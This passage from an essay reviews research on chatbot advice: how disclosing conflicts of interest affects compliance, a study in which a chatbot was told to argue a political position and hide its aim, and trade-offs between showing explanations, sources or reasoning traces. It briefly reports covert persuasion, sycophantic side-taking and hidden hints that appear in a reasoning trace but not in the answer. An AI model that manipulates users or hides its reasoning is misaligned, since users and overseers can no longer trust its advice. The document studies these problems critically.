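*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) also found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it. In one experiment, advisers stood to gain if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended that draw, 52% of people chose it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Refusing after the disclosure would have either implied that the adviser was corrupt or unkindly denied the adviser a prize. People complied less when they chose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone else.

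Much of that pressure should be weaker with a chatbot. Users usually decide alone, can wait until the next day, and have little reason to fear offending software, although someone attached to a companion chatbot might. Exaggeration is a more serious worry, because a company that knows a label will reduce sales could instruct its chatbot to push harder, even if the model doesn't feel entitled to anything.

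*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* shows that disclosure can substantially reduce a chatbot's influence when the chatbot can't adjust to it. Among UK adults who received no disclosure, a chatbot moved political views by 12.6 points out of 100. The effect was 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label, which is unsurprising because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. It was 6.3 points among people who saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot received no information about which disclosure people had seen, so it couldn't argue harder in response.

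That disclosure was also unusually damning. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosing an instruction to hide one's aim comes close to that. Ordinary commercial notices are milder. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a general warning and "Sponsored" labels brought only a small and uncertain reduction in influence. After the researchers explained everything, people who had seen the labels lost interest in their books as much as the others did, so the labels had evidently left out information they wanted.

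When advice favors the user's own interests, telling them who benefits doesn't warn them about the adviser. It may still make them feel guilty, but it could just as well confirm that the advice gives them what they wanted. Only an experiment on such advice could show which happens more often.

### One quarrel, three displays

The same advice can be displayed in very different ways. In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her brother returned her car last month with an empty tank and a scratched door, and mentioned neither. He has now asked to borrow it on Saturday for an appointment. In every version of the display, the chatbot's advice is "Don't lend him the car on Saturday."

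The first display is a confident summary: "I considered the empty tank, the scratch and his silence. He has shown that he doesn't respect your property, and I am confident that refusing is fair."

The second gives both sides: "One reason to refuse is that he returned the car damaged and without fuel, and didn't tell you. One reason not to refuse is that he may not have seen the scratch, and you haven't asked him. You lose little by refusing, but he may miss his appointment. I have heard only your account."

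The third shows no reasoning. Before the advice appears, she has to type what her brother would say happened and what would make a refusal unfair.

The confident summary treats silence as disrespect, which her story doesn't establish. The results on tone suggest that its last few words would make her more likely to refuse, whether or not that inference is sound. The two-sided version points out the missing fact and that he is the one who loses out. The questions leave her to find these things herself. That may work if she is calm, but if she is furious, she may type "he'd lie about it" and feel surer than before.

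To compare the displays, a researcher could count how many people decide to ask the brother about the scratch before refusing. Agreement with the advice would be a poor measure because neither the woman nor the chatbot knows whether he noticed the damage. A second version of the story, in which he has already admitted hiding the scratch, would show whether a display just makes people doubt everything. A good display should lead more people to ask him in the first version without making them much less willing to refuse in the second.

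### What the displays cost

Checking sources takes time. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question if it provided sources and 0.89 minutes if it didn't. An extra half minute is a small delay before deciding to cut off a parent, but it would be irritating for every question about a birthday present. People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, so they may learn to skip a chatbot's questions about its own advice if it adds them every time.

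More scepticism can also mean losing good advice. The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough calculation. If p is the share of questions on which the AI is right, then

people's accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

With only an explanation, people were right 78.2% of the time when Theta was right and 17.2% when it was wrong. With only sources, the figures were 73.4% and 31.8%. Sources alone therefore lead to more correct answers than explanations alone unless the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, replacing explanations with sources would lower people's accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. People given both were right more often than people given only an explanation, whether Theta was right or wrong, so the simplest improvement is to add sources and keep the explanation.

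The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If following bad advice does five times as much harm as missing good advice, the break-even point rises from 75% to about 94%. That ratio may be realistic when someone is deciding whether to accuse a relative of theft. Nobody knows p for advice of this kind, but there is more reason for caution when the person who would suffer from a mistake takes no part in the conversation.

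Companies could also reduce deference by hiding the reasoning trace, without taking up users' time. But the answer, which is what most people read, would still contain the justification. Hiding the trace would also remove one of the few places where users could check whether a chatbot simply took their side. In Young's tests, signs of a planted hint often appeared in the trace but not in the answer. A closed panel lets users open the trace if they want to check it, but it doesn't help someone like a user's brother, who is affected by the advice but never sees the conversation.
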